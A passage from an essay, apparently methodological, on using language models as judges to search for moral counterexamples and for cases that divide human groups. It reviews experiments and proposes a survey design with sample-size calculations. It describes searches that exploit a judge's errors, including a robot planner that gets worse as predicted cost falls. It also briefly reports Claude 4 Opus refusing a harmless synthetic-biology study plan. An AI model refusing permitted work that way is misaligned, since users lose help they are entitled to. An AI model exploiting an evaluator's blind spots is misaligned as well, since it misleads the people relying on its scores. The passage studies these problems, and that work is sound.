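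The study is about what words mean, not whether acts are wrong, and its raters were all philosophers or linguists at one university. So it can't show how often the public would reject a model's moral counterexamples, or whether different groups would reject different ones.

### Familiar words with a new meaning

For moral cases, the closest evidence comes from Schröder and colleagues, who changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a scenario in which somebody cuts off a local elder's beard to *shame* him became one in which they do it to *shave* him. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

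On the originals, the models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99. On the new versions, the correlation fell to .46 for GPT-3.5, .53 for GPT-4o-mini, .61 for Centaur (a model trained on the results of psychology experiments) and .64 for Llama 3.1 70B, the model Centaur is based on. People changed their ratings by 2.2 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings by only 0.42. The table gives average ratings for four of the pairs.

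| Original and new version | People, original | People, new | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| *Taking a shortcut* / *running* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
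| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

Suppose a philosopher is testing the principle that *it is wrong to help people escape a punishment they deserve*. A case refutes this principle if somebody helps a guilty person go free and people think that was right. GPT-4o-mini rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners 3.81 out of 4, so a search would report it as an almost perfect counterexample. But people rated the campaign −1.35 on average, so they leaned towards thinking it was wrong, as the principle implies. Their ratings also had a standard deviation of 2.93, the largest for any of the 60 scenarios, so many of them strongly disagreed with one another. The model's ten answers had a standard deviation of only 0.07, which gave no sign of this disagreement.

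The case of the shaved elder challenges the harm principle in the same way. Nobody gets hurt, yet the model rates the act as almost maximally wrong, while people see little wrong with it.

These scenarios matter for a search because the generator makes the same kind of changes when it writes variations on the best cases. If the judge's score depends on the familiar words and not on the changed ones, the variation keeps its high score even when the change has removed everything that people objected to.

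### Whether the rewordings were a fair test

Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that some of the new scenarios were close to nonsense, such as one about somebody who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". In their study, people rated the Schröder group's rewordings as much more confusing than the originals. People's moral ratings of the rewordings also varied more.

They then wrote 72 rewordings of their own that changed the meaning but still made sense. The models' correlations with people on these rewordings ranged from .89 for GPT-3.5 to .95 for GPT-5, and the errors were not significantly larger than on the originals. This is good evidence that changing a scenario's meaning doesn't by itself make a model worse at matching people's judgments. It also suggests that the fall to .5 or .6 exaggerates how badly models do on sensible cases.

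For the Schröder group's scenarios, the models were off by an average of 1.08 points more on the new versions than on the originals. Dillion and colleagues tried to explain this difference. Taking confusion into account reduced it to 0.63, and also taking disagreement into account reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the uncertainty runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the remaining difference could be zero or as large as the original one.

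Adjusting for disagreement also makes sense only for some purposes. A test of whether models understand reworded sentences can reasonably discount scenarios on which people's answers vary widely. But someone searching for counterexamples needs to know how the judge does on those scenarios. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that human variability reflects real controversy as well as noise, and that models' trouble with highly variable scenarios is itself a limitation.

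A search could at least filter out nonsensical scenarios by using GPT-5 to predict how confusing people would find them. These predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at .81. But the filter would probably keep both prisoner campaigns, because they are equally easy to understand.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model either group tested. The leading models of late 2026 may well distinguish shaving from shaming every time. That would remove the crudest errors, but a longer search could still find subtler ones.

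Emotional language could be one source of cases that convince the model but not people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding positive emotions to a scenario generally made models rate the act as more acceptable, and adding negative ones made them rate it as less acceptable. Human raters didn't follow this pattern and differed a lot from one another. Remorse was an exception, making the act more acceptable to both the models and all the human raters. A generator that happens to add disgust to the doorstop story could therefore raise the story's score without making the act seem any worse to most people. The program would keep that version and build on it, even though it wasn't designed to look for emotional wording.

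### Variations that move the model more than people

Some changes to a case are morally relevant, and people respond to them too. For these changes, the question is whether the judge responds as much as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which someone has a good reason to break a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations on each. One spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced the strangers with the person's own family.

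The researchers asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family version had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by the suffering version (10.5) and the consequences version (8.3).

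In a search for counterexamples to *do not kill*, the score is the share of the judge's answers that approve of the killing. If the judge gives more weight to consequences than people do, the search will favour cases where the killing prevents larger and larger disasters, and the score will rise faster than human approval does.

A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the variations as they did. With verdicts sorted into "break the rule", "keep it" and "ambiguous", Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on half of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in the family versions had a correlation of only .09 with theirs. OpenHermes, a small older model, matched people on just 35% of the originals but followed their shifts better than most models did when the variation added suffering (.61) or consequences (.52). A judge's agreement with people on a starting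 case is therefore weak evidence that it will be right about the variations a search produces from that case.

The human data in this comparison are noisy, though. Each person saw one version of each dilemma, so if the four versions were equally common, about 33 people judged each one. The standard error on the shift between two versions can then reach 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Noise of that size would produce low correlations even for a model that responded exactly as people do. Averaged over the 20 dilemmas, the standard error is still up to about 3 points, so the difference between 12.2 and 8.3 could be chance. It is well established that models respond to such variations, but the evidence that they rank the three kinds differently from people is only suggestive.

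Other evidence also suggests that models handle combinations of details less well than single ones. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison across 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the effect of a single factor more reliably than the way one factor changes the effect of another. The models also often exaggerated the effects. Counterexamples usually depend on a combination. For example, people don't object to using a jar as a doorstop or to keeping a father's ashes, but they do object to using the jar that holds his ashes as a doorstop.

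### When a longer search makes the result worse

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, a longer search still finds cases that people condemn more, although the judge's scores exaggerate more. But rare, large errors can lead a longer search to cases that people condemn less. Suppose the judge is accurate except on one case in 1,000, where it gives the top score to a perfectly acceptable act. A search through ten cases has a 1% chance of including such a case. A search through 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one through 10,000 is almost certain to include one. A search that includes such a case selects it, and people condemn it less than the case a shorter search would have selected.

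Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured a decline like this in robot planning. Their planners rely on a world model, a program that has learned to predict what a camera will see after a series of actions. The method resembles the search for counterexamples:

1. The planner draws 300 possible series of actions at random.
2. The world model predicts where each would lead, and gives it a cost that is lower the closer the predicted result is to the goal.
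3. The planner keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws 300 new ones that resemble them, and repeats the process, normally for 30 rounds.

The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether it worked. In one task, the robot has to get through a door between two rooms. The success rate over 148 problems reached 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

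Tian and colleagues explain that some plans get a low predicted cost because they work, and others because the world model is wrong about them. A longer search can pick up more of the second kind. This explanation applies to any search of this kind. The world model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling plans that would fail from plans that would succeed (0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Moral judges have a similar problem. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings had no relation to how far they were from people's ratings (a correlation of −.02), and that GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident where it was further off.

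Longer searches didn't always do this much damage. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. Limiting the robot's actions to the range in the training data helped in the room task but not in another task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions in an unusual order. In the room task, the failed plans exploited mismatches between the position labels and the pictures in the training data.

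A planner can adjust its actions in tiny steps and test thousands of them in seconds, so it can home in on an error precisely. A generator of moral cases has to write a readable story, and its changes are larger and less precise, which probably makes it slower to exploit its judge. But errors are easier to detect in planning, because a simulator can show immediately that the robot has ended up on the wrong side of the wall, and ethics has no equivalent check.

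Experiments have shown that judges make errors on moral cases that a search could collect. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, people rejected about half of the counterexamples that the judge accepted. A search that selects cases by score will favour such errors as a matter of arithmetic, but we can only infer from other kinds of search how quickly this happens and whether the winning cases eventually get worse. A philosopher could test this by running the same loop on the harm principle for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases and showing up to 20 of the best cases from each run to a few hundred people. With one verdict per case at a cent each, the judge would cost about $110. If people condemn the acts from the longest search less than those from a shorter one, while the judge condemns them more, the extra searching has made the results worse.

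## Searching on purpose for cases that divide people

A search for counterexamples finds contested cases but doesn't mark them as contested. A philosopher could instead search for them deliberately, to learn which cases divide people over a principle and who is on each side. She would have to change the score the program optimizes, and the new score would depend on what people think. Models can write the cases and help choose which ones to show people, but people have to supply the verdicts.

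### Two scores to search for

To find cases with a low consensus level, the program can score each case by the chance that two people picked at random disagree about it:

D(x) = 2 · h(x) · (1 − h(x))

This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.18 for a 90–10 split, 0.48 for a 60–40 split and 0.5 for an even one. To find cases that separate two groups, *a* and *b*, the program can use the difference between their shares:

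G(x) = |h_a(x) − h_b(x)|

The two scores pick out different cases. In both of the imaginary countries described earlier, opinion about the man with the doorstop is evenly split, so *D* is 0.5. But *G* is 0.9 in the country where villagers and city dwellers disagree, and 0 in the other. A high *G* doesn't guarantee opposite majorities. If 95% of one group and 60% of another condemn an act, *G* is 0.35, even though most people in both groups condemn it. To find cases that count against a principle for only one group, a philosopher should also require *h_a* to be above 0.5 and *h_b* to be below 0.5.

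She can combine either score with a condition on the judge, for example that *m(x)* is above 0.95 or below 0.05. The program then looks for cases where the judge gives a near-certain answer but people disagree. Relying on the judge would mislead her most in these cases.

A model can only estimate these two scores, because both depend on what people think. If half of Poland changed its mind about the doorstop tomorrow, both scores could change, but the model's answers would stay the same. Dillion and colleagues asked models to estimate how widely Americans' ratings of each moral scenario would vary, and GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real values at .53. If the estimates and the real values both follow bell curves, the 10% of cases with the highest estimates would include only about a third of the 10% that divide people most, though that is more than three times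 as many as picking at random would find. *G* is even harder to estimate, because the model has to predict each group's opinion separately, and models' estimates of national opinion are worst outside the West.

### A large search for disagreement between models

The closest working method looks for cases that divide models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, were testing model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They reasoned that a vague or contradictory specification gives models inconsistent training, so the models will respond differently in the situations it fails to settle. Their method has six steps:

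1. They take a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude expresses in real conversations, and draw 150,000 random pairs.
2. For each pair, a model writes a user's request that forces a trade-off between the two values. It also writes versions in which the user clearly favours one side. Three models share this work, which produced over 410,000 usable scenarios.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI respond to each request.
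4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus writes a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then places the twelve responses on the scale.
5. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve placements, for whichever of the two values gives the larger figure.
6. The researchers keep scenarios that score at least 1.5 and remove near-duplicates.

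For example, a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. If six models' responses are at 5 and six are at 1, the score is 2 and the scenario is kept. If eleven are at 5 and one is at 0, the score is about 1.4 and the scenario is dropped, so one dissenting model is usually not enough to keep a scenario.

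To remove near-duplicates, the researchers turn each scenario into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then repeatedly selects the scenario furthest from those it has already chosen. It multiplies the distances by the disagreement scores, so when two scenarios are nearly the same, it tends to keep the more divisive one. Without this step, a search that found the jar of ashes scenario might return hundreds of versions of it. More than 70,000 scenarios divided most of the models, and 43,960 remained after the near-duplicates were removed.

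Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement predicted problems with OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows how often a majority of the judges flagged responses as non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one response flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
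| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence of a faulty specification, because the more five responses differ, the more likely it is that one of them breaks a rule. The last column is better evidence, because if five different responses all fail, perhaps no response could have satisfied the rules. The share of scenarios with all five responses flagged rose from 0.7% at the low end of disagreement among OpenAI's models to 9.7% at the high end. Still, the judges passed at least one response in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios in the last row, and they agreed only moderately with one another (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

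### Whether people disagree about the same cases

The twelve models are a poor substitute for a sample of people because developers train them on much of the same internet text and tune them in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests both as reasons why different companies' models make similar mistakes. It found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .74 to .82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a panel of better models might disagree less even if people disagree just as much. For example, if people split 55–45 over the doorstop and all twelve models side with the majority, the models show no disagreement.

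Models can also disagree where people would not. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to help a user plan a course of study in synthetic biology because of a safety filter. Few people would object to the request. Forced choices can create disagreement as well. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". These two options made up 48% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model. If such models have to pick a side, they may pick different ones without any real preference, and a search program will record a disagreement.

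In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how closely disagreement between models follows disagreement between people. They used 14 political science tasks that involve sorting texts into two categories, such as whether or not a text uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 models sorted 100 texts per task by the same written rules. For each text, the researchers calculated the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of models that chose one of the categories. This is the formula for *D*, with models in place of people.

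In the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, the models' average disagreement score was 0.075 when all three coders gave the same answer and 0.250 when they were split. In the other seven tasks, the scores were 0.085 and 0.239. The score is 0.14 when one of the 13 models dissents and 0.26 when two do. Even on texts that divided the coders, then, the models disagreed only about as much as if two of them had dissented.

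For a search, disagreement between models has to predict disagreement between people, not just the reverse. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues also gave online workers (165 in all) the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher on the texts that divided the models. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful clue to where people will disagree, at least when the task is sorting political texts.

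Other evidence is less encouraging. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people and models looked for moralizing language in texts. The models agreed more often on passages that moralized (43%) than on those that didn't (24%), while people agreed less often on passages that moralized (22%) than on those that didn't (57%). The models seemed to rely on surface cues, while people seemed to notice subtler cases. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tested whether a single model's certainty tracks human agreement. On one set of texts the relation was inconsistent, although people agreed most on the texts each model was most certain about. None of these tasks involves judging whether an act is wrong, so a philosopher would have to check whether models' agreement or certainty tracks human agreement on moral cases before relying on it.

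### Changing one detail at a time

Finding a case that divides two groups doesn't show what they disagree about. Villagers might condemn the man with the doorstop because of what he owes his father, or because they think human remains are sacred. Comparing versions of the case that differ in one detail can help tell these reasons apart.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) described an early way to generate such versions in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They started with a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma, had GPT-4 fill in the details, and assembled the pieces into stories. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives the community of it. The harm can be a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, and it can be avoidable or happen anyway because the city has ordered the work.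 Noor can do the renovation herself or fail to stop a colleague from doing it. These three choices give eight versions of each story, so 50 stories produced 400 test items.

One hundred people rated the versions of ten of the stories. They found the harm less acceptable when it was avoidable and, to a smaller extent, when it was a means to an end. Whether Noor acted or stood by made no clear difference. Each version got about 20 ratings, enough to estimate the average effect of a detail across many stories but too few to show how people divide over a single version. GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing means from side effects, so the researchers generated those two versions separately and supervised that step.

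A philosopher could treat the doorstop case in the same way. Suppose 90% of villagers condemn the man in the original case, but only 40% do in a version where his father had once joked about making a good doorstop. The father's wishes evidently matter to them. If 90% condemn him in both versions, they probably object to how he treats human remains.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) use people's verdicts to find which details of a scenario matter. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including stealing, lying and euthanasia, and 101 people each judged 50 of them, choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support". For each kind of act, a program goes through the scenarios one at a time, adding each to a cluster with a similar distribution of verdicts or starting a new cluster if there is none. It later merges clusters that have become similar. For example,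 a scenario in which a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night got 59% support, 24% neutral and 18% blame, and joined a cluster with a similar distribution. A language model then lists features that distinguish the clusters, such as "late at night", and the program learns how strongly each feature predicts a scenario's cluster.

Clusters are useful for this search because they can represent a divided verdict, not just a majority. The system's predictions matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 30% when the researchers asked the same models directly. That is a weak baseline, since guessing among three answers would get 33%. Each scenario had only about 17 human verdicts, so I estimate from the clustering rule that roughly one scenario in eight would fail to match its own cluster by chance, although later merging can repair some of these errors. Morlat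 and colleagues suggest that a future version should collect more verdicts where the system is uncertain or where people disagree.

### A search that asks people

These methods can be combined into a search for divisive cases:

1. **Choose the groups and the question.** The philosopher decides whose disagreement she wants to study, say younger and older adults in Poland and Brazil. She offers "it depends" as well as "wrong" and "not wrong", and reports it separately.
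2. **Generate cases.** Several models write cases to which the principle applies, along with versions that change one detail.
3. **Make a shortlist.** The program removes near-duplicates and ranks the rest by the models' disagreement and their estimates of *D* or *G*. It fills a fifth of the shortlist with cases picked at random, because people may disagree about cases on which all the models agree.
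4. **Ask people.** Members of each group judge a random selection of the shortlisted cases, say how confusing each one is, and say whether anyone in it comes to harm.
5. **Update the search.** The program uses the verdicts to improve its estimates, and the generator sees which cases divided people and which didn't. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
6. **Retest and report.** New people judge the most divisive cases. The philosopher publishes each case with the verdict distribution in every group and the number of people asked.

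The panel in the third step should contain different models, not one model with different personas. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between models from different companies to decide which parts of a dataset experts should examine. In its preliminary tests, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert the model was told to imitate.

### How many people to ask

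A few dozen people are enough to tell a contested case from one on which a group nearly agrees. Suppose a group splits either 60–40 or 90–10 on a case, with the majority condemning the act, and the philosopher wants to know which. She can ask 24 members and call the case contested if six or more dissent. If the true split is 60–40, she will wrongly call it agreed 4% of the time. If it is 90–10, she will wrongly call it contested 3% of the time. With 50 people and a cut-off of 12 dissenters, both errors fall below 1%.

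Other questions need more people, as these approximate figures for each group show.

| What she wants to know about a group | People needed |
|---|---|
| Whether it splits 60–40 or 90–10 | 24 |
| The share who condemn the act, to within 10 points | 96 |
| Whether it splits 60–40 or 50–50 | 270 |

The second figure is for 95% confidence, and the third is for a 5% chance of each kind of error. So showing that a 60–40 group has a majority takes about ten times as many people as showing that it is divided.

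Small samples also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose two groups are both evenly split, and she asks 24 people in each. The two shares will differ by about 12 percentage points on average through chance alone. Across 100 such cases, the largest difference will be about 40 points. This is the same selection effect, with sampling noise in place of the judge's errors, and it is the reason for retesting the selected cases with new people.

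The cost is manageable for two groups that are easy to reach. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka put the cost of a typical survey response at several dollars. If 24 people in each group judge each of 100 cases, and each person judges 20 cases for $5, the first round takes 240 people and costs $1,200. Retesting the 20 most divisive cases with 100 new people per group costs another $1,000. Collecting all 8,800 verdicts from a model instead would cost $88. The cost of human verdicts rises with each added group and round, and would be much higher for groups that researchers have to visit in person.

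### Correcting many model estimates with a few human verdicts

Even with this budget, the philosopher can't put thousands of shortlisted cases to people. If she wants to know how divisive they are on average, she can use prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It averages a model's predictions over all the cases, then subtracts the model's average error on the cases that people have judged:

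average D ≈ (1/N) Σ f(x̃_i) − (1/n) Σ [f(x_j) − D(x_j)]

Here *f* is the model's estimate of *D*, the first sum covers all *N* shortlisted cases, and the second covers the *n* cases that people judged. She can measure *D* for those by counting how many pairs of respondents disagreed. The 95% interval is

± 1.96 · √(σ_e²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_f that of the estimates.

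Suppose the model's estimates of *D* average 0.45 across 2,000 shortlisted cases. People judge 100 of these cases, picked at random. On those 100, the model's estimates average 0.46 but people's disagreement averages 0.35, so the model overestimates *D* by 0.11 on average. The corrected average for all 2,000 is 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval is about ±0.02.

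The correction works however biased the model is, but the model saves human effort only if its estimates are informative. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human classifications with a program's predictions and 449 without them. A judge that is certain about every case would save the philosopher no effort. If she calculated *D* from the judge's own verdicts, it would be near zero for every case, so the errors would vary as much as people's disagreement does. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of unhelpful predictions. With the best weight, predictions that correlate with the human figures at .53 make 100 human-judged cases about as informative as 139 without predictions.

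The 100 cases have to come from the shortlist, because the method assumes that the cases people judge come from the same distribution as the cases the philosopher draws conclusions about. Reusing older human judgments of ordinary cases would break this assumption. The model's estimates of *D* might be only 0.02 too high on ordinary cases, but subtracting 0.02 from the shortlist's estimate gives 0.43, when the true figure is about 0.34. The shortlist was chosen for its high estimates, so overestimates are more common in it. Asking people about thousands more ordinary cases would make the philosopher more confident in the 0.43 without correcting it.

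Angelopoulos and colleagues have a method for correcting a known difference between two sets of cases. It gives more weight to the ordinary cases that resemble the shortlisted ones. To use it, the philosopher would need to know how much more likely each case was to appear on the shortlist than in the ordinary set, and the ordinary set would have to include cases of every shortlisted kind. Neither condition is likely to hold after several rounds of new variations. Drawing a fresh random sample from the final shortlist would be simpler.

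Prediction-powered inference also gives only an average. She can't use it to learn how villagers divide over the doorstop, so she still needs people's verdicts on every case she wants to publish.

### Confusion, unrepresentative panels and exaggeration

People may disagree about a case because they understood it differently. In Dillion and colleagues' data, ratings varied more for scenarios that people found more confusing (a correlation of 0.38). Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their sorting tasks with clearer definitions, and agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A search for cases that divide people will therefore favor vaguely written ones unless it also screens for clarity.

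Confusion isn't the whole explanation, though. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described (0.92) but much less about which decision was right (0.32 to 0.36), so they could agree on an important fact and still reach different verdicts. The philosopher can check for this by asking about the facts as well as the verdict, as Haidt and colleagues did when they asked whether anyone was hurt. She can also clarify the case and ask new people. If the split disappears, it probably came from the wording, but she must make sure the clarification hasn't added a morally relevant fact. For example, saying that the father would have laughed at the doorstop makes the story clearer but also makes the son's behaviour easier to excuse.

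An unrepresentative panel is harder to correct, because reweighting can't make up for people who never join, such as the poorer adults at the night school in Recife. If the only Brazilians who take part are students, the philosopher could miss a case that divides rich and poor Brazilians, or mistake a difference between rich and poor for one between Brazil and the United States. She should recruit people offline where she can, and otherwise call the groups what they are, for instance "Brazilian students" rather than "Brazilians".

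Critics could also object that a search for division will make people look more divided than they are. A published list of 100 contested cases leaves out the thousands on which people agreed. The randomly chosen cases in the shortlist provide a comparison. If 60% of the cases the program picked split a group more evenly than 70–30, but only 15% of the random ones do, the researcher should publish both figures. Even the lower figure describes only dilemmas the generator wrote on request, and most of the moral judgments people make in a day are easier.
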